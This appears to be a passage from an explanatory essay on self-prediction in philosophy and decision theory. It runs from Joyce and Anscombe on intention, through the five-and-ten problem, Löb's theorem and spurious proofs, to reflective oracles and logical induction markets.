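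Tossing a coin could help her if Death can't predict how it will land. If the coin sends her to Aleppo, she learns nothing about where Death is waiting, so she has no new reason to stay. Joyce warns, however, that somebody could penalise her for tossing a coin, and that she might ignore the result. If Death can foresee when she will ignore it, her choice is again evidence of where Death is waiting.

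The credence she settles on can also depend on how she thinks about her own freedom. Joyce discusses an example by Andy Egan in which you are aiming a gun at a king whose death would bring a golden age. About 30% of people in your position have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, and 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of those who don't. Killing the king is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 because his men will torture you, and not shooting is worth 0.

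At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks worthwhile. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so the more strongly you expect to shoot, the worse it looks. You settle when the probability that you have the lesion reaches 50%. This happens at a 60% credence that you will shoot if you hold fixed what each act reveals about the lesion, and at 40% if you hold fixed how the lesion affects people's acts. Joyce associates the 60% with a person who thinks her choice is unconstrained by the lesion, and the 40% with a person who thinks the lesion partly causes it. He prefers the second approach but says he has no principled argument against the first. Two people with the same evidence and goals can therefore settle on different predictions of themselves.

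### Knowing what one will do by deciding

People usually know what they are going to do because they have decided to do it. In 1958, the philosophers Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that this is the normal way to be certain of one's own future actions. They wrote that a man who claims to predict his actions with certainty by induction from his past behaviour implies that those actions are to some degree involuntary. This seems too strong, because a man who has eaten porridge for breakfast for thirty years can predict from that record that he will eat it tomorrow, and still eat it because he wants to.

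In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe explained how an intention differs from a forecast. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Philosophers now say that the two lists have different *directions of fit*, meaning that they differ in whether the list has to fit the world or the world has to fit the list.

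David Velleman, by contrast, treats an intention as a kind of belief. If Alice is sure that believing "I will go to the beach" would make her go there, and that believing "I will go to the museum" would make her go there instead, then she may believe either one, whatever her past behaviour suggests. Once she adopts either belief, she will have good evidence for it. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. She can't get the answer wrong, just as no answer can be wrong to the question "What will your answer be?" on Ismael's computer.

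Joyce builds on this idea. On his account of deliberation, Alice's credence that she will decide on the beach rises and falls as the beach looks better or worse to her, and she has decided once she is certain. Her belief makes itself true, so it is not wishful thinking. Joyce also holds that a free agent's beliefs about her current choice need not match her earlier evidence about it. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007), he argues that a deliberating agent can create new evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between her acts and the state of the world.

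In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) think this leaves little real disagreement between Joyce and Levi. Levi reserves "prediction" for a judgement based on independent evidence, while Joyce also uses it for the belief that Alice forms by deciding. On either view, Alice's announcement on Friday that she will go to the beach is a self-prediction, though its source is unusual.

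Epistemic freedom also doesn't make earlier evidence worthless. Liu and Price describe a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but someone who knows the coin is weighted can still predict which it will be. Similarly, Alice is free to believe that she will go to the museum if she decides to go, but her brother may still have excellent evidence that she won't decide to.

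Once Alice has made up her mind, her announcement depends on her knowing what she has decided and expecting to carry it out. Joyce assumes that an agent who regards an act as under her control is certain she will do it if she decides to. That is reasonable for raising an arm now, but less reasonable for getting up at six tomorrow to go running. Suppose Alice has gone running on twelve of the twenty mornings after she decided to, but on only one in twenty of the mornings when she hadn't. Her decision is then strong evidence that she will run, because it raises the probability from 5% to 60%, but it doesn't justify certainty.

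The rest of the uncertainty comes from weakness of will. Alice can reconsider at six in the morning, just as another routine could overwrite the noon program's memory cell at 11:50. If she stays in bed, Anscombe would say the mistake is in what she did, not in what she said the night before. But a friend who relied on her announcement and waited in the park at six was still misinformed. She could have told him, "I've decided to come, but I only manage it about half the time." That statement combines what she knows by deciding with what she knows from her record, and a person can evidently have both kinds of knowledge at once.

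Joyce therefore limits the freedom to ignore evidence to the act a person is deciding on now, which excludes acts that will depend on her later deliberation. Frank Ramsey had noticed the same distinction in 1929. He thought a person could ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a factual question about her future conduct, but only by "dissociating" herself from her future self.

### Planning around one's own weaknesses

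It is sometimes wrong to treat one's future conduct as a factual question. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White imagines asking a friend what he will do with a large sum of money he has just received. The friend says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack, though he agrees that it would be better to save it or repair his house. He says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anybody who knows him would predict the same. His forecast may be accurate, but he is speculating about something he has to decide.

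People should sometimes plan around such forecasts. In another of White's examples, you are deciding whether to call your mother on Mother's Day or send an email. A friendly call would be better than an email, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel, which would be worse. Suppose a friendly call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10. If the probability that you will be cruel is 60%, calling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so you should send the email. You should call only if that probability is below 30%.

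The argument that deliberation crowds out prediction doesn't apply here, because you are deciding whether to call and predicting what you will say later. But the philosopher Berislav Marušić raises a broader objection, that if how you speak to your mother is up to you, you should decide to be kind instead of consulting the evidence about whether you will be. On his view, relying on the evidence is *epistemic evasion*, which treats your own conduct as if it were out of your control.

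White replies that you can accept full responsibility for what you would say on the phone and still recognise that you can't settle it now. You could resolve to be kind, but you have good reason to think that you would abandon the resolution during the call. Expecting to fail also doesn't always justify giving up. White imagines a criminal, Green, standing outside a police station, who expects that if he goes in to confess, he will walk out without saying a word. If confessing is important enough, he should go in anyway. For example, if confessing is 100 units better than staying outside, and walking out in silence is only 1 unit worse, then even with a 10% chance of confessing, going in is better than staying outside by an expected 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 units.

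But expected values give the wrong answer in some other cases. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret, but he is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal it eventually. He reasons that he might as well reveal it tonight, when it would make him popular with the people he is with. Suppose keeping the secret forever is worth 10, betraying it is worth −5, and the popularity is worth 2. If Pierre has a 95% chance of betraying it later for no benefit, staying silent tonight is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.25. Revealing it tonight is worth −5 + 2 = −3, so revealing it has the higher expected value.

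White thinks Pierre is giving in to his weakness, whereas the person who emails her mother is trying to limit the harm her own weakness would do. Pierre had always wanted to be popular, and had already judged that this wasn't a good enough reason to betray his friend. The prediction gives him no new reason to do it. He only uses it to dismiss his reasons for staying loyal. White therefore proposes a constraint against opportunism: people may not use their own expected wrongdoing or imprudence to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better or stronger. He says the same of a man who should be on a strict diet but eats a pizza because he expects to give up the diet soon anyway.

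This seems right about Pierre, partly because acting on his forecast by talking tonight would remove the remaining 5% chance that he turns out to be a loyal friend. The diet case is less clear. If the man will give up within days and a few days of dieting do nothing for his health, then eating a salad today gives him less pleasure and benefits nobody. White's constraint would still forbid the pizza. It is a principle about taking responsibility for oneself, and following it can leave a person slightly worse off.

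The gambler could use his forecast to protect the money, by putting it into an account that he can't open for a year or asking his sister to look after it. The prediction "I will gamble it away" would then turn out false because he took it seriously. He needed to know that he would gamble the money away if he kept it within reach, and this conditional prediction can remain true whatever he does with the money.

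## The program that proves theorems about its own action

The gambler needed only one conditional prediction, but an agent that compares its options needs one for each option, including those it will reject. A program can get these wrong even if it has complete information, plenty of time, and no tendency to defy predictions.

The standard example is the *five-and-ten problem*. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. *Embedded Agency* models this with two programs, an agent A and a universe U. Each refers to the other's source code using the same technique that lets a program print its own.

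```
A:  for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences like
      "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y"
      (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
    if the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take 5
    otherwise, take 10

U:  if A takes 5, pay 5
    if A takes 10, pay 10
```

A searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what A does and about what PA itself can prove. We assume that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true.

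If the search is long enough, A finds a valid proof that favours the 5 and so takes the 5, even though U gives more for the 10.

### Löb's theorem

The existence of this proof follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "P is provable in PA". Then:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

If PA can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then PA can prove P. PA can also prove this fact about itself, written □(□P → P) → □P.

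Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that the condition concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about PA. If we think PA is sound, we accept □P → P for every sentence P, but PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. For example, if P is "1 = 0", then □P → P is equivalent to "PA is consistent", so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency.

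The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. If L is provable, then PA proves "if L is provable, then P".
2. PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves "L is provable". Together with line 1, this means that PA proves P.
3. So □L implies □P. By our assumption □P implies P, so □L implies P.
4. Line 3 is the sentence L itself, so PA has now proved L.
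5. L is therefore provable, and by line 3, P follows.

### The spurious proof

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then A's search finds a proof of a sentence in which the 5 pays more than the 10.
3. So A takes 5, by A's code.
4. So U pays 5, by U's code, and the first half of P is true.
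5. A doesn't take 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. So P is true.
7. Lines 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs, so PA can carry out the same reasoning. PA therefore proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. So A finds a proof of P and takes 5.

The self-prediction in this argument is correct, since PA can prove that A takes 5 and A does take 5. The conditional about the 10 is true in the logician's sense, but only because A never takes the 10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof of this conditional a *spurious proof*. More experience wouldn't correct the mistake, because A gets the 5 dollars it expected and never sees what the 10 would have paid.

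Once PA can prove that A takes 5, it can also prove "if A takes 10, U pays 0", "if A takes 10, U pays a million" and any other sentence that begins the same way. These sentences are all vacuously true, so they don't help A decide. A person holding the 5 who says "if I had taken the 10, I'd have ten dollars" means something that the logician's "if" doesn't capture. Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to any action the agent won't take. Calculating that action's value then requires dividing by zero, as it did for Alice when her credence in going to the beach was 0.

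The problem arises when the agent compares actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein's note from a 2013 workshop, considers an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action is good enough, for instance that it pays at least 7 dollars. This agent relies only on a conditional about the action it actually takes, which can't be vacuous because its condition is true. But somebody has to choose the standard. If it is 3 dollars, the agent may take the 5, and if it is 12, neither bill qualifies. Fallenstein adds that an agent with a fallback action, which it gives up only for something provably better, is vulnerable to the same problem. A is such an agent, with the 10 as its fallback.

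### How long the search has to be, and in what order

Line 2 of the argument moves from "a proof exists" to "A finds one". A commenter in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objected that these are different claims, and he is right that the step needs support. If A's search had no time limit, A would find any proof that exists, but it would never finish searching, so it could never reach its fallback and take the 10. With a time limit, A can take the 10, but it might stop before it finds the proof of P.

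*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) closed much of this gap with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if A considers proofs of up to k symbols, the proof of P has to mention the number k, but writing k takes only about log k digits, so the limit exceeds the length of the proof once k is large enough. A takes the 10 after a short search but the 5 after a long enough one, so extra computing time makes its choice worse. The search length at which this happens isn't known, and Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P.

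Löb's theorem can also lead programs to cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program called DupocBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. If "both cooperate" were provable, two copies of DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem they do cooperate when the limit on their proof search is large enough. A finite proof settles what both copies will do, so they avoid an endless regress in which each has to prove what the other will prove. Full self-simulation, by contrast, never reaches an answer. Duclaux and colleagues checked their framework with the proof-checking software Lean 4.

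A's design favours the 5, since any proof with x greater than y triggers that action and the 10 is only the fallback. *Embedded Agency* also considers an even-handed agent that takes whichever action is favoured by the first proof it finds. If this agent looks at short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the honest proof needs only two lines of U's code. But if U performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10 dollars, the honest proof has to include that calculation. The spurious proof doesn't depend on what the 10 really pays, so it can leave the calculation out and may be shorter. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, uses this to show how a preference for short proofs can mislead an agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance.) His main example is an agent that acts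 on any valid proof it is given, so whoever picks the proofs can make it choose the worse action using only valid ones.

In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly when the search order matters for one class of agents. Each agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA can prove a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payouts in a fixed order and records the first one that PA can prove the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payout. If the possible payouts are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the 10-dollar bill, there are nine combinations of which payout the agent tries first for each bill. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, it takes the 5-dollar bill in only two of them, when it tries 0 first for the 10-dollar bill and either 5 or 10 first for the 5-dollar bill.

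Those two cases show why. Suppose PA could prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. Then "the 10 pays 0" would be vacuously provable and would come first in the agent's search, so the agent would record 0 for the 10. It would record at least 5 for the other bill, so it would take the 5. PA can follow this reasoning if it can prove facts about the order of the agent's search. PA therefore proves that if "the agent doesn't take the 10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent doesn't take the 10.

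### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair that its users call *playing chicken with the universe*. Before the agent compares any payouts, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives an algorithm for an agent with an oracle, which for the two bills looks like this:

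```
if PA proves "A does not take 5", take 5
if PA proves "A does not take 10", take 10
for each action, find a payout that PA proves it leads to
take the action with the highest payout found
```

Suppose PA proved "A does not take 10". The agent would then take the 10 (or the 5, if PA had also proved "A does not take 5"), so PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so it proves neither sentence. Now suppose PA proved the spurious "if A takes 10, U pays 0". PA can also prove "if A takes 10, U pays 10" from U's code, and together these imply "A does not take 10", which PA can't prove. The agent can therefore find only the true payouts, and it takes the 10.

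Slepnev first wrote that a violation would make the system inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. PA can't always verify what an agent with an oracle does, so it could prove a falsehood about the agent without contradicting itself. If the agent's search has a time limit instead, its run is a finite calculation that PA can check step by step. A violation would then mean that PA proves both that the agent takes the 10 and that it doesn't, so assuming that PA is consistent is enough to rule one out.

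The rule makes the agent its own counterpredictive device, since it acts against any proof it finds about what it will do. With two actions, a proof that it takes the 10 is also a proof that it doesn't take the 5, so the agent can't prove in PA which bill it will take. The argument above still predicts that the agent takes the 10, because it assumes that PA is sound, which PA itself can't prove. A colleague can follow that argument, and a separate routine on the agent's own computer could derive the same prediction from PA plus this assumption, as long as the rule checks only proofs in PA.

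Benson-Tilsen lists several drawbacks of the rule. The agent deliberately undermines its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. But he proves that, for the agents he studies, something equivalent is the only search strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the payouts are. The agent has to start by trying to prove, for every action, that the action yields the highest possible payout. If it could prove that it won't take the 10, it would then also prove, vacuously, that taking the 10 yields the maximum, so it would take the 10.

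No real program has an oracle, so a practical version has to limit the length of the proofs it considers. The limit should be much higher for proofs about the agent's own action than for proofs about payouts. Otherwise the agent could accept a spurious proof without finding what that proof implies about its action.

### Recognising a spurious conditional

We could instead try to separate spurious conditionals from genuine ones by how hard they are to prove. One of Slepnev's readers suggested that a conditional is spurious if its shortest proof starts by proving that its condition is false. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by changing the proof system to make some proofs longer than others.

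*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where a misleading conditional isn't vacuous in the usual way. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10", and takes action 2 otherwise.

Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA has proved that conditional. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the payout is 10. Since the payout is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA has proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So PA is inconsistent and the payout is 0. PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

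Nearly all mathematicians think PA is consistent, so they would expect action 1 to pay 10, but the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Playing chicken with action 1 wouldn't help, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, it would also prove, vacuously, that action 1 pays 10, and the agent would already take it. So vacuous truth explains the original five-and-ten problem, but avoiding it doesn't guarantee sensible conditionals.

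### Cutting the agent out of its world

The problem seems easy from outside, because we can replace A with a program that always takes the 10 and see that U pays 10. *Embedded Agency* points out that this works because whoever describes the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe. An embedded agent has only one world, which already contains it, and has to work out for itself which part of that world to replace.

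Making the cut is easy with the two bills but harder if the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose A plays against an exact copy of itself, and each program can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If A replaces only itself, it will conclude that it should defect, although its copy will do whatever it does. To replace the copy as well, A first has to recognise it, and a copy may be written in different code. Benson-Tilsen keeps the troublesome conditionals because he wants agents that can recognise their copies by logical deduction.

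A more recent proposal, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, would have the agent ignore the difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it in advance. One reader agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem, but replied that it is basically causal decision theory, so it may fail on the harder problems that led people to study proof-searching agents. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that embedded agents need a theory of *counterpossibles*, conditionals whose condition is logically impossible. They discuss two attempts, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search, but no theory is generally accepted yet.

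### Exploring at random

A little uncertainty about its own action lets an agent calculate what would happen if it acted differently, but doesn't make the answer sensible. Many people first respond to the five-and-ten problem by pointing to this uncertainty, since a real agent's hardware might always fail. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose that going left is worth 1, and that going right would be worth 50 to a healthy agent but −100 to a damaged one. The agent expects about −100 from going right, because it only ever goes right when damaged. So it keeps going left, which is why it never goes right when healthy.

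*Epsilon-exploration* goes further by making the agent actually take each action with some small probability. An agent that faces the two bills a thousand times, and chooses at random in 2% of the rounds, will take each bill about ten times in those rounds and learn that the 10 pays more. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew in advance that it wasn't about to explore, it could treat its ordinary choices as a separate case and ignore what it had learned from exploring. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent that becomes too sure of its next action should take a different one, which is a version of playing chicken that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

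Random actions can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, but Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers it a larger problem that exploratory actions may be unrepresentative. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent gets the bill it takes plus a bonus of 100 dollars times the probability a predictor gave to its taking the 5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent knows, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. The bonus in each round is therefore the same whichever bill the agent randomly picks. Taking the 10 always earns 5 dollars more, so the agent learns to take it. If it takes the 5 in only 1% of rounds, and the predictor expects this, it earns about 11 dollars a round. An agent that predictably took the 5 in 99% of rounds would earn about 104.

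*Embedded Agency* makes the same point with a job interview. A candidate for a security guard job is interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the candidate because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject the kind of person who steals. A candidate who experimented with random thefts would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about habitual theft. Exploration works in the ordinary five-and-ten problem because U's output depends on which bill the agent takes, not on whether anyone expected the choice.

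Some recent theories build uncertainty about oneself into the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that learn to predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world, including about other agents that resemble it, so it can account for its copies without first finding them in the code. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that doesn't plan its whole future. It chooses each move by estimating what will happen if it makes that move and then acts as its self-model predicts. It doesn't know which strategy it will follow, much as people make plans without knowing whether they will keep to them. Neither agent needs to prove what it will do before it acts. But predictions about actions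 an agent rarely takes still rest on little experience, or on experience from unusual occasions like the cosmic ray.

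## The forecaster that gives probabilities for its own output

The predictor facing Holton's box has to press one of two buttons, while a forecaster that gives probabilities can choose any number between 0 and 1. If the probability of the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one correct forecast.

### A poll that allows for its own effect

Herbert Simon made this point about elections in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made it about social forecasts in general the same year. They were answering the worry that people's reactions to a published forecast must spoil it. Simon considered voters who join the side ahead in the polls and voters who rally to the underdog.

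Suppose a candidate gets a share 0.6 − 0.2p of the vote when a pollster publishes a forecast that she will get a share p. A forecast of 60% then gives her 48%, a forecast of 48% gives her 50.4%, and a forecast of 50.4% gives her 49.92%. The forecast comes true only when p = 0.6 − 0.2p, so the pollster must forecast 50%.

A solution always exists if her share changes continuously with the forecast. Let f(p) be her share after the forecast p. When p is 0, f(p) − p is at least 0 because her share can't be negative. When p is 1, f(p) − p is at most 0 because her share can't exceed 1. Since f is continuous, f(p) − p must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. For several candidates, Simon used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, which guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from a suitable set to itself. The set of all possible divisions of the vote is one such set.

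The theorem doesn't give the pollster a way to find the fixed point. Repeatedly correcting the forecast works in this example only because the voters react weakly. Suppose they overreact, so that her share is 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 50% would still come true. But a pollster who starts at 60% and keeps publishing corrections will go to 35%, 72.5%, 16% and 100%, and then alternate between 0% and 100% forever. To find the right forecast, he needs to know how people react. Even then he may not learn who will win, since in both examples the only forecast that comes true is a tie.

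A real electorate is finite, so the share changes in steps. If each of a million voters changes sides at a different published figure, the share never jumps by more than one vote, and some forecast is correct to within one vote. But with only one voter, the share can jump from 0 to 1.

### A rebel with a threshold

*Does deliberation limit prediction?*, an essay by the philosopher Amanda Askell, describes a rebel named Bob who behaves like an electorate of this kind. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, including Bob's as long as he doesn't see the forecast. When he does see it, he takes the action if the forecast probability is below 50% and doesn't if it is 50% or higher.

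No forecast shown to Bob matches what he does. If the forecast is below 50%, he is certain to act, so it should have been 100%. If it is 50% or higher, he is certain not to act, so it should have been 0%.

Askell uses Bob to support the claim that it isn't always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information, if the agent doesn't decide at random. The last condition is needed because a forecast of exactly 50% would be correct if Bob tossed a fair coin whenever he received it. But the coin's probability of making him act has to match the 50% threshold. If it made him act only 30% of the time, every forecast would still be wrong, including 50%.

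Bob doesn't need a special coin if his reaction changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose a second rebel has a threshold of 80% but can't read the display very precisely. He always acts if the forecast is 79% or lower, never acts if it is 81% or higher, and in between his chance of acting falls evenly from 1 to 0. His chance of acting is now a continuous function of the forecast, so there must be a forecast that equals the chance of acting it produces. Here it is about 79.4%.

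Suppose Bob is as strict as before, and the machine shows him 49.99% on odd days and 50.01% on even days. He acts only on the odd days. Anyone who rounds to whole percentages sees a forecast of 50% every day and an action every other day, so the forecasts look perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events with a forecast of 50% happen half the time, and likewise for other percentages. But anyone who reads all the digits can tell every day what Bob will do.

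Askell also mentions a version in which Bob takes the machine's place and tries to rebel against his own prediction. She points out that after he decides and before he acts, he may be unable to avoid predicting his action accurately. If so, he can't rebel against that prediction.

### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) makes the predictor random instead of the rebel. It starts with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If the players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, they can't both predict each other correctly, since the loser would have chosen differently. If each simulates the other, neither finishes.

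Fallenstein and colleagues therefore imagine an oracle that any program can consult. The programs may also toss coins. A question to the oracle consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may consult the same oracle. For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, a *reflective oracle* follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
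- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

We can now write a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than ½, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than ½, the oracle would always answer yes, so 1 − x would be 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than ½, the oracle would always answer no, so 1 − x would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be ½.

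All the randomness is in the oracle's answer, and the program itself is deterministic. The oracle randomizes independently each time it is consulted, so a colleague who asks it the same question learns nothing about which answer the program got.

The oracle has to do this for infinitely many programs, including programs that query the oracle about each other. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues list the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the probability that each program returns 1, and describe how to revise the list. The new probability of a yes is 1 if the program's probability of returning 1 is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if it is exactly at the threshold. The new probability that a program returns 1 is the average of the probabilities for the states it could be in one step later. If a revision can leave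 the list unchanged, the list describes a reflective oracle.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because the answers jump at the threshold, as Bob's behaviour does. But a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani allows a rule to have a range of permitted results, and a version of it covers infinitely long lists. Letting the oracle choose any probability at the threshold fills in the jump. On a graph of Bob's behaviour, this adds a vertical line from 1 to 0 at 50%, which contains the point where the forecast and his probability of acting are both 50%.

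Agents that use a reflective oracle can handle the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 1 to taking 10 dollars and 0.5 to taking 5 dollars. A helper program returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes the 10 if the answer is yes. The probability is greater than ½ exactly when taking the 10 has the higher utility. The agent gets these utilities from a model of what each action would cause. This lets it avoid spurious proofs, but its designers have to supply the model, and in doing so they have already separated the agent from the rest of its world.

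### Why no program can be this oracle

We can adapt an argument from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) to show that reflective oracles aren't computable. Suppose a program could always calculate, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes. We could then write a program T that calculates this probability for the question "Does T return 1 with probability greater than ½?" and returns 0 if the result is above ½, and 1 otherwise.

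T tosses no coins and never consults the oracle, so it always returns the same digit. Its probability of returning 1 is either 0 or 1, so the oracle has to give a definite answer. Even with an error of one third, T can tell which answer that is, so it returns the opposite, and the oracle is wrong. The earlier program that defied the oracle caused no contradiction because it only received the result of a toss, whereas T would know the odds.

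Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approach the oracle's probabilities, although in general nobody can tell how close a given guess is. They deduce that a program can't use a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem, because the oracle's random answers leave out too much information.

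*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers only questions about programs that stop within a time limit. T cannot make such an oracle wrong if T needs longer than that limit to calculate the oracle's probabilities. As with Lloyd's deciders, the predictor then has to be slower than the programs it predicts.

Leike and colleagues used the oracle for a problem about agents that learn to predict each other. An agent can learn another's strategy only if it considers that strategy possible from the start, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet because the best reply to a set of strategies is often not in the set. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other agent defects, and defect from then on. The best reply is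 then also a strategy of this kind. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, the best reply may be one that neither considers.

With a reflective oracle, the set can include every computable strategy and the best replies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this from two possible outputs to any finite number. It proves that when agents with such beliefs repeatedly play a known game, they come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. With the oracle, the paper's self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, also has beliefs about its own strategy that are consistent with what it does.

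### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable forecaster that uses no randomness. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will output, and revises them every day. A slow theorem prover supplies the sentences proved so far, and the forecaster is designed to assign good probabilities to the others long before their proofs arrive.

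Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% is a price of 70 cents. Each trader is a program that computes its orders for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

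Suppose the sentence for day n is "the nth digit of π is a 7", and the market always charges 20 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share a day receives 20 cents each time and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep charging 20 cents. If there is no efficient way to predict the digits, its price settles at about 10 cents. Bob's machine could use the same method to forecast the output of a program it doesn't have time to run.

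Now let the sentence for each day be "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". Every price seems to offer traders an easy profit:

| Today's price | The sentence is | Profitable trade |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | true | buy a share and gain 70 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sell a share and gain 50 cents |
| 60 cents | false | sell a share and gain 60 cents |

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each day's sentence nevertheless converges to 50 cents as the days go on. If the sentences use another threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price converges to that threshold.

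This is possible because the traders' orders have to change continuously with the price. A trader can, for instance, buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and adjust its order evenly in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents. It can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. The price can't stay at exactly 50 cents, because every sentence would then be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would gain 50 cents each time.

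The price ends up very close to 50 cents, sometimes just below and sometimes just above. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half. This resembles the machine that showed Bob 49.99% and 50.01%, except that the differences shrink towards zero, and no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by guessing which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. Every sentence is still either true or false, and once the day is over, anyone with enough computing power can find out which by calculating the price precisely.

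### How the market sets its prices

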